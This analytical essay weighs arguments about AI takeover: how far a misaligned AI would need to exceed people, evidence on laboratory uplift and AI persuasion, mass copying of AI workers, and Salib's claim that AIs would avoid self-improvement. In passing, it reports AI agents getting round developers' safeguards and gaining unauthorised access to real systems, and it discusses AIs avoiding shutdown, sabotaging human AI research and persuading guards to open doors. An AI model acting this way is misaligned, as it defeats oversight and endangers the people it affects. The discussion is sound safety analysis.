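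Some people who replied to Collier argued along these lines. One wrote that "there is some level of intelligence where your safeguards fail", and noted that AI systems had already got around their developers' safeguards many times. Another expected people to drop out of the process eventually, as happened in chess, where human-machine teams now make more mistakes than machines alone. The chess comparison is a good reason to doubt that people will remain useful as defenders. It doesn't show that machines working on people's behalf would lose, because chess programs are also very good at defending.

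Collier's point is not necessarily reassuring, because the weaker the resistance, the less ability a takeover would require. If people had already put AI systems in charge of electricity grids, payrolls and weapons, a system of modest ability might be able to do enormous damage. Nobody can therefore tell from studying the AI alone how far it would have to exceed human experts to overthrow humanity.

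### Is the conclusion built into the definition?

In his reply to Collier, Harms explained that the "it" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and wrote that if developers accidentally build one, it will take over the world. He also defended the book's claim that people could not control a "sufficiently advanced" misaligned AI, saying it was true basically by the definition of "sufficient". Collier replied that a system capable of taking over the world is of course capable of taking over the world, but that it was not at all clear to her that every misaligned superintelligence would have that capability.

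The case for AI catastrophe depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If a superintelligence is by definition able to beat any safeguard, then anyone who builds a misaligned one will lose control of it, but it is much harder to show that anyone will ever build one. High scores in mathematics and programming are evidence that AI may come to exceed people in cognitive tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that it could get past any safeguard. If the definition covers only cognitive performance, the scores are relevant, but the claim that people would lose control becomes a prediction that needs an argument. The case can use either definition, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

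The accusation can also be made against the definition of intelligence. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the same book, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for defining intelligence as "predicting" and "steering" the world. If steering is part of intelligence, then any sufficiently intelligent system will shape the world by definition. The reviewer objects that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a journey time but cannot clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online material that the two abilities blend into each other, because accurate prediction sometimes requires steering, such as running an experiment. The reviewer replies that this shows only that a system unable to act will make worse predictions, and that a weather model able to run experiments still would not control the weather.

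The reviewer has the better argument in this exchange, but makes a weaker claim about present AI. According to the review, language models cannot act in the world, and the parts of AI agents that plan and carry out actions rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. In Tarsney's description of language agents, however, a user supplies a goal, the language model develops the plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the results. Most of the steering therefore comes from the trained model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way to act on the world that their developer had not intended to give them.

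Definitions of power have the same problem. Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's observation that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is easy to prove that power is useful, and "for that very reason" uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even elementary results can be informative. For instance, his definitions imply that an agent would sometimes take a risk to gain power, which is a prediction about behaviour.

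A better response to the charge is to drop the definition and argue from evidence that general skill carries over to new obstacles. The main example is people, whose brains evolved in small groups that hunted, gathered and dealt with one another. Nothing in that life rewarded a talent for nuclear physics or orbital mechanics, yet people went on to build reactors and land on the Moon. A machine that exceeded people in virtually all cognitive tasks might likewise overcome obstacles that nobody had trained it to deal with. One commenter who disagreed with Collier put this as "general intelligence generalizes", and another noted that new generations of word-predicting programs had turned out to be able to play chess and cheat on tests.

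This is strong evidence that general skill exists and can spread very widely, but it is weaker evidence about speed and opposition. People who lived 30,000 years ago had brains much like ours but did not build nuclear reactors. Reactors became possible after people had accumulated more knowledge and tools and begun working together in larger numbers, which took thousands of years and many failures. The physicists who built them also had no opponent in the uranium itself. Human dominance over other animals is a closer parallel to a takeover because animals do resist, but no other species has planned its defence against humanity.

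### Physical obstacles

An experiment does not run faster because the person who designed it is cleverer. Suppose that a laboratory project has ten rounds. In each round, the researchers spend two weeks thinking about the latest results and designing the next experiment, and another two weeks running it. The project takes 40 weeks. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the two weeks of thinking to about three and a half hours, or 0.02 weeks, so the whole project would take

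10 × (0.02 + 2) = 20.2 weeks

This is about half the original time, not a few days. Thinking a million times faster would still leave 20 weeks of experiments.

To finish much sooner, the AI would need to change the experiments. If its judgement was good enough to need only four rounds instead of ten, the project would take about eight weeks. If no round depended on the results of an earlier one, it could run all ten at once and finish in just over two weeks, but it would need ten times as much equipment and space. A good simulation might replace some of the experiments, although Collier doubts that the necessary data exist for the bioengineering in takeover stories. The AI could eventually get around slow experiments, but thinking faster would help little, and some of the other methods require resources that it would first have to obtain.

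Physical work also requires practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs) could help with this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

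The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the group with the models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the 22 intermediate steps tracked, that group was ahead at 21. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

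The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results still make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave a very large benefit, even though such models already outperformed experts on some written tests of biological knowledge.

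The participants faced both physical and cognitive obstacles. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn by watching. In the DNA task, the models often gave people incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which are cognitive mistakes that better models may stop making. The trial also tested novices, who may not notice when an AI's advice is wrong. An expert working with the same models might have gained more, and so might a novice who was better at using them.

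An AI that had to manage without people doing physical work for it would face a harder problem. In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) places the point when AI could become self-sufficient after recursive self-improvement, with a heading to the effect that it all depends on humanoid robots. Until such robots exist in large numbers, an AI will mostly need people to carry out physical tasks.

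### Human obstacles

An AI could get people to act for it by paying them, tricking them or persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of persuasion, four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

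The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people by about 13 points on average. They did better than every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
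| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to spend about eight hours preparing them, and could win up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average improved by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The human experts caught up only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how much people's views changed. False claims were about as persuasive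 as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

Speed therefore affects the two kinds of obstacle very differently. In the laboratory example, thinking a hundred times faster only halved the time, because the experiments still took just as long. In these conversations, writing quickly and at length seems to account for most of the advantage, because the other person could read claims much faster than a human opponent could type them.

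The fourth experiment tested whether people would also act. After a conversation with the AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

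Most of the effect on people's opinions wore off. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect in the first three experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would make the changes last.

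These results are good evidence that AI is better than skilled people at one form of persuasion, but a takeover would need more than that. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, and little was at stake. Someone guarding a data centre or a weapons store would have a strong reason to refuse, might know that they were talking to an AI, and could stop reading. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, an AI also has to reach people before it can persuade them, and platforms can put identity checks in its way. But an AI might not need to change anyone's mind for long. A few minutes of agreement would be enough to get someone to open a door or send a payment.

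### Capability without power

The distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became powerful mainly through knowledge and technology, since their biology has hardly changed, and that AI can add to human power in the same way. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, while more and more human work consists of directing AI systems.

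In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI capabilities to take a long time to affect the world, because new methods have to become products, and people then have to adopt the products and adapt to them. He sees a "big gap between models and products". This fits the wet-lab trial, in which models with excellent test scores gave novices only modest help.

The most serious reply is that a capable system can acquire power that nobody meant to give it. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and Tarsney's framework counts gaining them as gaining power. A system that is good at earning, hacking or persuading could therefore use its skills to get resources, and use those resources to get more. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale when they gained unauthorised internet access. People may also hand over power willingly. One commenter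 on Harms's post, who did not expect a sudden takeover, thought that AI systems would gradually assume more control over the world. He compared them to genetically enhanced humans who rise through companies and governments by ordinary means because they are better at the work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first. But it argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs.

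Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction survives these objections, but their optimism does not follow from it. Their optimism is a prediction about Collier's second input, that people and institutions will keep enough control to stop capability from turning into power. Parts of that prediction can be tested, such as their essay's forecast that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make this forecast look less secure than it did in 2025, but they don't refute it, because giving some pence to a children's charity is not clearly against the giver's interests.

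The same results may also support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the influence could go to the companies that build the most persuasive systems, because those companies decide which positions their models argue for. People would then hold the power that comes from the AI's capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although it might be very few people.

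## Powerful AI that does not improve itself

An AI could become very powerful without working on its own design. Training might give it general ability, developers might make it more capable by scaling it up, or a company might run millions of copies of a system no smarter than a person. An AI able to improve itself might choose not to, because the improved version might not share its goals.

### Humans and natural selection

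Humans are the clearest example of general ability without self-improvement. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring people who left more descendants, and nobody redesigned their own brain. The process had no plan and did not improve itself, yet it produced the general ability that later took people to the Moon. Training a language model is similar in that an automatic procedure keeps changes that improve the model's score, and the developers do not need to understand the resulting abilities.

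The human example is less helpful as a precedent for power, which came mostly from accumulated knowledge and tools. Each advance made the next one easier, which is also a feedback loop, though one that improves knowledge instead of brains. Someone who thinks AI would need recursive self-improvement to become powerful could argue that people needed something like it too. The best reply is that a model trained on human writing starts with the results of that loop, so it doesn't need thousands of years to rediscover chemistry.

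### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, became superhuman without redesigning itself. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules, and it beat the strongest existing program in each.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and it usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to imitate the moves the search found and to predict who won. The improved network guides a better search, which supplies better examples for the next round.

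Engineers wrote the search procedure and the training process, and the network never changes either. Getting better at Go did not make it better at designing Go programs. Each version of the network does help to train the next, so one could call the training recursive self-improvement in a very broad sense.

AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can far exceed people without redesigning itself, but its skill is narrow. According to a summary by the reviewer Peter Wildeford, which Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chess and Go programs did not stop at the human level, so they expect AI to overtake people at one thing after another until it is better at everything. That is a large step from board games, because AlphaZero could play millions of games at no risk and learn who had won at the end of each one, and no AI can practise overcoming governments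 that way.

### Systems that people scale up

Language models are much broader than AlphaZero, and until recently people did nearly all the work of improving them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote grammatical text that made little sense. GPT-4, released four years later, could answer difficult questions about science, law and history. OpenAI made this progress mainly by using more computing power, more data and better training methods, and AI systems could give researchers very little help at the time. General skill therefore rose a great deal with almost no recursive self-improvement.

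It is harder to say whether the same approach could take AI past the human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists. One reason it gives is that developers can enlarge an AI more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal. The institute also expects weak AI systems to be better than people at some things and worse at others, so AI may never be simply "human-level" at any point.

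This is a good reason to doubt that progress will stop at exactly the human level. Still, people may not be able to carry AI far beyond that level at a reasonable cost, because ideas get harder to find and training runs get more expensive. Progress driven by people would also probably be slower than self-improvement, but it could still produce a system with enough general ability to be dangerous.

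### Many copies of a human-level AI

An AI might not need to exceed human abilities to be powerful if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer could do, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

The answer depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that developers create such an AI around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing one by the other gives

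10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the United States armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

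In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a more modest figure for the near future. He expects that by about 2027 a developer could reuse its training hardware to run millions of copies of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people. He adds that the response time of the physical world may slow them down.

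Karnofsky attributes most of the danger to these numbers. He compares the copies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The copies add power rather than general ability. In a comparison with equal resources, each copy would score the same as one capable person, but there would be hundreds of millions of them.

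The argument assumes that somebody has already built an AI that can do everything a remote worker can do, including long and unfamiliar projects, and that its copies work together against humanity. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that the copies do this "for some weird reason" and leaves the question of motive to later posts. He also needs the second assumption to answer the objection that different companies and governments would have their own AI systems to keep each other in check. Having many owners would not help if all the systems cooperated against people, but it might help a great deal if the systems served their owners.

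Large numbers of AIs could also speed up technological progress without any single AI becoming smarter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even if AI's contributions to its own software never become self-sustaining, computing power soon stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

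AI research effort can grow much faster than human research effort even if no AI becomes smarter. If the computing needed to run a given AI falls tenfold each year and the computing available for running it grows 2.5 times, the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If each starts at one unit, the total rises from 2 units to about 26 in a year.

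Thirteen times the effort would bring less than thirteen times the progress. If researchers duplicated each other's work so much that λ was only 0.5, progress would be about 3.6 times as fast, and shortages of laboratories might reduce this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument excludes only recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, because the AI researchers could still make AI cheaper to run. With that qualification, it is a good argument that AI could change the world quickly without an intelligence explosion. It does not show that AI would take control, since the new technology might belong to the people who ordered the research.

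### The AI's own alignment problem

Most writers on AI risk expect a capable AI to improve itself if it can, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes this view and lists self-improvement alongside self-preservation and control over the environment. The idea goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises the four subgoals he expected of any efficient goal-directed system: becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

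The first two can conflict. An AI that makes itself more efficient might change its goal in the process, and judged by its present goal, a more capable AI with a different goal could be worse than no improvement at all. The AI therefore faces the same alignment problem as human developers.

Whether an AI would see the danger depends on how it evaluates its future. Suppose an AI wants to win chess games and discovers that it can change its goal to losing them, which is much easier. If it judged the future by the new goal, it would make the change because it would expect to succeed every time. If it judged by its current goal, it would refuse because it would expect to lose. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences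 of the change and judges them by its current goals.

Their result assumes ideal agents, but real ones make mistakes. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goals as it repeatedly modifies itself. For example, if each change preserved 98 per cent of those goals, only about 36 per cent would remain after 50 changes. Incomplete knowledge of the world does not cause this exponential drift.

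Neither paper studied language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as an open question how well goals and safeguards would survive when systems based on such models revise themselves many times.

### Salib's argument

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by University of Houston law professor Peter Salib, makes the fullest case that capable AIs would refuse to improve themselves. Salib accepts the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI would be dangerous to people: high capability is compatible with any goal, some subgoals such as acquiring resources are useful for almost every goal, and alignment is hard. He argues that these reasons apply equally to an AI considering whether to create a better AI. He uses "fear" to mean only that AIs would act as if they were afraid.

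The argument has three premises:

1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the result.
2. Such an AI would probably recognise the danger before it could remove it.
3. AIs that wanted to avoid self-improvement could cooperate to prevent it.

Salib supports the first premise by going through the ways an AI might try to keep its successor aligned. For example, an AI whose job is to make paper clips could give its successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores its work in training. But if that formula counts only the clips that each AI makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and the successor will be better at getting it.

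The AI could instead arrange for both of them to share a single score. This may fail too, because training often teaches an AI to value something that merely tends to accompany a high score. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake. Similarly, the first AI may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor learns to value casting them. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would consider this a failure.

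Salib cites an experiment in which an AI made this kind of mistake. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. They then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

An AI might avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. Salib thinks this could also go wrong, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. If its goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy is a rival. Running on faster hardware would be safer for the AI, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. The underlying difficulty is that nobody can yet find a model's goals among its billions of weights, and Salib sees no reason why an AI of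 roughly human ability would do better.

This also bears on Karnofsky's argument, because if copies of an AI were rivals, they would not automatically cooperate against humanity. But Salib also thinks AIs may be better than people at reaching agreements, so his paper doesn't settle which effect would be stronger.

For the second premise, he considers the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. The outcome depends heavily on which comes first.

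| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves itself at first, then stops until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognising risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognising risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognising risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it is able to improve itself | Low |
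| Alignment before both of the others | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because he expects AI to solve easier problems first. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is probably harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. Human abilities show the same order. Most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous machines, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none have solved alignment.

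He also argues that the dangerous rows are less alarming than they look. If alignment were easier than improving AI, human researchers, who can already improve AI, should be about to solve it. The conditions that would make an AI confident about its successors would therefore also help people.

The argument needs the third premise because a race could push AIs into improving themselves even if each would prefer not to. Salib thinks AIs could escape such a race more easily than people can. They might be able to show each other their code to prove their intentions, and at first there would probably be only a few of them. He suggests they might also sabotage human efforts to build more capable AI. He predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

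The argument is weakest at the last condition. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI to superhuman levels without help from self-improving AI, and that his argument does not cover narrow tools that researchers use to improve AI. Developers decide which models to train, and they already assign AI systems a good part of the work. The models can explain the risk of misaligned successors, as Salib found with GPT-4 in 2024, but they are still useful for AI research. Perhaps their goals are too unstable for them to want to protect, or perhaps they simply do what users ask.

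An AI that did want to protect its goals might still improve itself. If it expected its developer to replace it within six months, refusing would not preserve its goals for long, and it might prefer a successor of its own that shared most of them to a replacement that shared hardly any. Salib makes a good case that self-improvement would be risky for an AI, but that doesn't show it would be riskier than waiting.

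### Sable

Sable, the fictional AI in the story in the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also reluctant to improve itself. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable tries to improve itself and finds that it has an alignment problem of its own. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would alter its fundamental goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing what it wants.

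So Sable puts off self-improvement and pursues its goals with the abilities it already has. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, it makes a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, and comes to understand its own thinking completely. It can now write a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. That version does the same, and Sable soon becomes a superintelligence. By then, people have already lost control of the world.

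Sable is what Salib's most likely case might look like if an AI recognised the risk of improving itself and waited. Salib expects the wait to give people a chance to solve alignment first, but in the story the AI is dangerous enough while it waits. Harms writes that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that couldn't improve itself much, to show that their main argument doesn't depend on an AI being able to do so.

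They do not think the delay is likely to protect anyone. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they find it entirely plausible that this would have easily led to superintelligence.

The story's important assumption is that an AI too limited to redesign itself safely could still defeat humanity. The plot can show that this assumption fits with the others, but not that it is true, so it gives skeptics no reason to accept it.

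### Is takeover easier than self-improvement?

KvmanThinking (2025) suggested in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* that an AI would be able to take over the world before it could improve itself without losing its goals. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. If an AI changed its own weights, it might replace its goals with others that it would not endorse. To avoid this, it would have to think carefully about philosophy and its own mind. KvmanThinking argued that only a very intelligent AI could do that, and that an AI that intelligent could take over the world instead.

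If this is right, people who say self-improvement is what makes AI dangerous have the order backwards. KvmanThinking thought this mistake also makes people expect catastrophe too soon.

In one of several objections from other users, faul_sname imagined a hundred AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not share their goals. The hundredth builds one anyway, because it doesn't care or wrongly thinks its successor will be loyal. Caution would then do little to prevent self-improvement and would mainly determine which kind of AI carried it out.

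KvmanThinking replied that any AI with goals would want its successor to pursue them. But faul_sname pointed out that present agents do not behave like that. An agent told to speed up GPU code reorders operations and writes tests, and is very unlikely to ask whether the code will help train a competitor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds questioned why anyone should be confident that an AI capable of improving its successors would have fixed preferences that lead it to protect its goals. Charlie Steiner thought that AIs that kept modifying themselves would eventually settle on goals and protect them, but might start out relatively incoherent, like a language model or a person.

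In the simplest reply, Josh Snider agreed that takeover would probably be easier than building a more powerful AI with exactly the same values. But he thought this would not prevent disaster, because once AI systems are capable of improving AI, their makers will have them do it. An AI's reluctance matters only if it can refuse, and developers who notice it refusing may train it to be more willing.

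These replies are strong objections to the idea that AI will not improve itself until it can do so safely. They do not refute KvmanThinking's comparison, which has a different weakness. Preserving goals through self-improvement is mostly an intellectual problem, but a takeover, as Collier argued, also depends on how people respond. An AI that was brilliant at understanding neural networks might therefore be able to preserve its goals but not to take over.

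An AI can probably overcome some real obstacles long before it can safely redesign itself. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing used their existing abilities to reach real computer systems without authorisation.

### Why there is no pure case

No current AI model is a perfect example of general ability without recursive self-improvement, because earlier AI systems helped to build it. In the LessWrong discussion, Snider noted that developers had created the current versions of Claude and ChatGPT with help from previous versions. He left open whether the models intended to improve themselves. Salib's argument concerns this intentional kind of self-improvement. An assistant that fixes errors in training code contributes to recursive self-improvement whether or not it has any view about its successors.

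How much AI assistance matters to a model's development depends on what the developers could have done without it. If they would have built the same model six months later, the assistance sped up the work but was not necessary for the model's ability. If people could never have found the training methods themselves, that ability depended on recursive self-improvement. GPT-4 fairly clearly did not depend on it, because people did nearly all the work. The question gets harder to answer with each new model, as AI systems do more of the research and fewer people can say what they would have achieved alone.

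## Self-improving AI without general ability

The opposite case is an AI that repeatedly improves itself but stays poor at nearly everything else. If such an AI is possible, people could infer little about how well AI can overcome obstacles from the news that recursive self-improvement has begun.

### A machine that only makes training cheaper

An AI system could improve itself with only one skill, finding ways to train AI models with less computing. If a model costs $100 million to train and the system finds changes that halve the cost without making the model worse, its developers can use the same changes to train a better version of the system, which then looks for the next saving. If each cycle halves the cost again, the model costs about $98,000 to train after ten cycles. This would be recursive self-improvement, and it would count as rapid progress in most of the growth models, since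 they measure efficiency and not intelligence.

If the electricity company doubled its prices, or a chip supplier decided to sell to a rival instead, the system could do nothing about it, because it cannot negotiate, run a factory or plan against an opponent. Repeated cycles of self-improvement bring it no closer to doing these things.

Its gains could still spread beyond AI research. The system might become a better negotiator by becoming better at AI research, or somebody might use the more efficient training to build a different system that negotiates well. With training about a thousand times more efficient, the developers could give a general-purpose model a thousand times as much training on the same computers. That model's general ability might then rise a great deal while the system that made this possible stayed narrow.

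The idea that an AI would gain negotiating skill as a by-product depends on the transfer premise, the claim that skill at AI research raises skill at everything else. If this premise is false and nobody deliberately builds a general system, an AI that is good at AI research never becomes a superintelligence.

### Do abilities rise together?

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) states the premise precisely. Its argument for an intelligence explosion is meant to work even if there is no single thing called intelligence, so it uses two capacities, G and H, instead. G amplifies itself, because a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. H is any ability people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world. Most such abilities do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only if they are linked to a capacity that does. In Chalmers's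 example, G is programming ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning.

The link can be tight or loose. Under what he calls strict tracking, whenever system a has more G than system b,

H(a) ÷ H(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

so a system with twice the programming ability is at least twice as good at the other thing. Loose tracking requires only that, for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. Chalmers needs only the loose version to conclude that H will eventually go far beyond human levels, provided that no disaster intervenes and that people and machines go on building successors.

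But loose tracking leaves the timing almost completely open. Suppose each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last and takes three months to build. If a hundredfold gain in negotiating skill requires a thousandfold gain in G, it arrives after 73 generations, or about 18 years. If it requires a millionfold gain in G, it takes 145 generations, or about 36 years. The premise is true in both cases, but people would have twice as long to prepare in the second. If negotiating skill eventually stops improving however high G goes, the premise is false.

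Chalmers points out that the premise only requires the abilities to rise together in some type of AI that designers can keep building, not in every possible AI. He adds that G need not bring H itself, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a system that cannot negotiate might still be able to build one that can.

Chalmers suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make any explosion in AI ability an interesting one, but he does not claim to have shown this. He calls the extent of the correlation "a substantive open question" and grants that an explosion in programming skill might not improve the ability to solve social problems or wage war. The familiar evidence for a correlation comes from people, who tend to do well on many kinds of mental test if they do well on one. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, g, though others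 regard g as a statistical artefact. Chalmers points out that a correlation that holds among humans may not hold among machines.

Human teaching shows how a self-improvement loop could strengthen one ability without improving others. In a reply to his commentators, Chalmers parodies Good's argument, building on a remark by a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. He defines a superteacher as a teacher whom people have taught to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that each generation could pass on gains as large as its own, because human brains have limits. If it could, and schools judged each generation only by how well it trained the next, they might produce teachers who were superb at training other teachers but could not explain long division to a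 child.

### Abilities follow practice

Present AI systems look more like those trainers than the transfer premise suggests. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they become good at what they have practised rather than drawing on a general store of intelligence. He notes that AI systems outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while consistently losing at tic-tac-toe. Such examples date quickly because developers repair failures once they notice them, but Reed counts the repairs as evidence too. The company Mechanize builds training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. By its own account, one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. This work would be unnecessary if skill at programming transferred freely to other tasks.

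Reed argues that programming is a special case because the written record of programming is the work itself. For most other work, the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of the steps. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes fluent strategy advice for the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

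Reed considers several ways around the lack of data. AI researchers might invent a method that learns from far less data, but that would not help where there are no relevant data at all. They might simulate the missing practice, but they would still have to check against the world whether an improvement was real. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a widely used test. Some information also does not exist until people act. For example, no one knows whether customers will buy a product until somebody offers it to them. Reed also describes preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks on a strategy, and the other players make it useless within minutes.

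The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that an AI improving itself inside a sealed data centre would seem to approach superintelligence on its tests but disappoint everyone outside the data centre. He thinks superintelligence is possible, but that AI will have to work in the economy to reach it.

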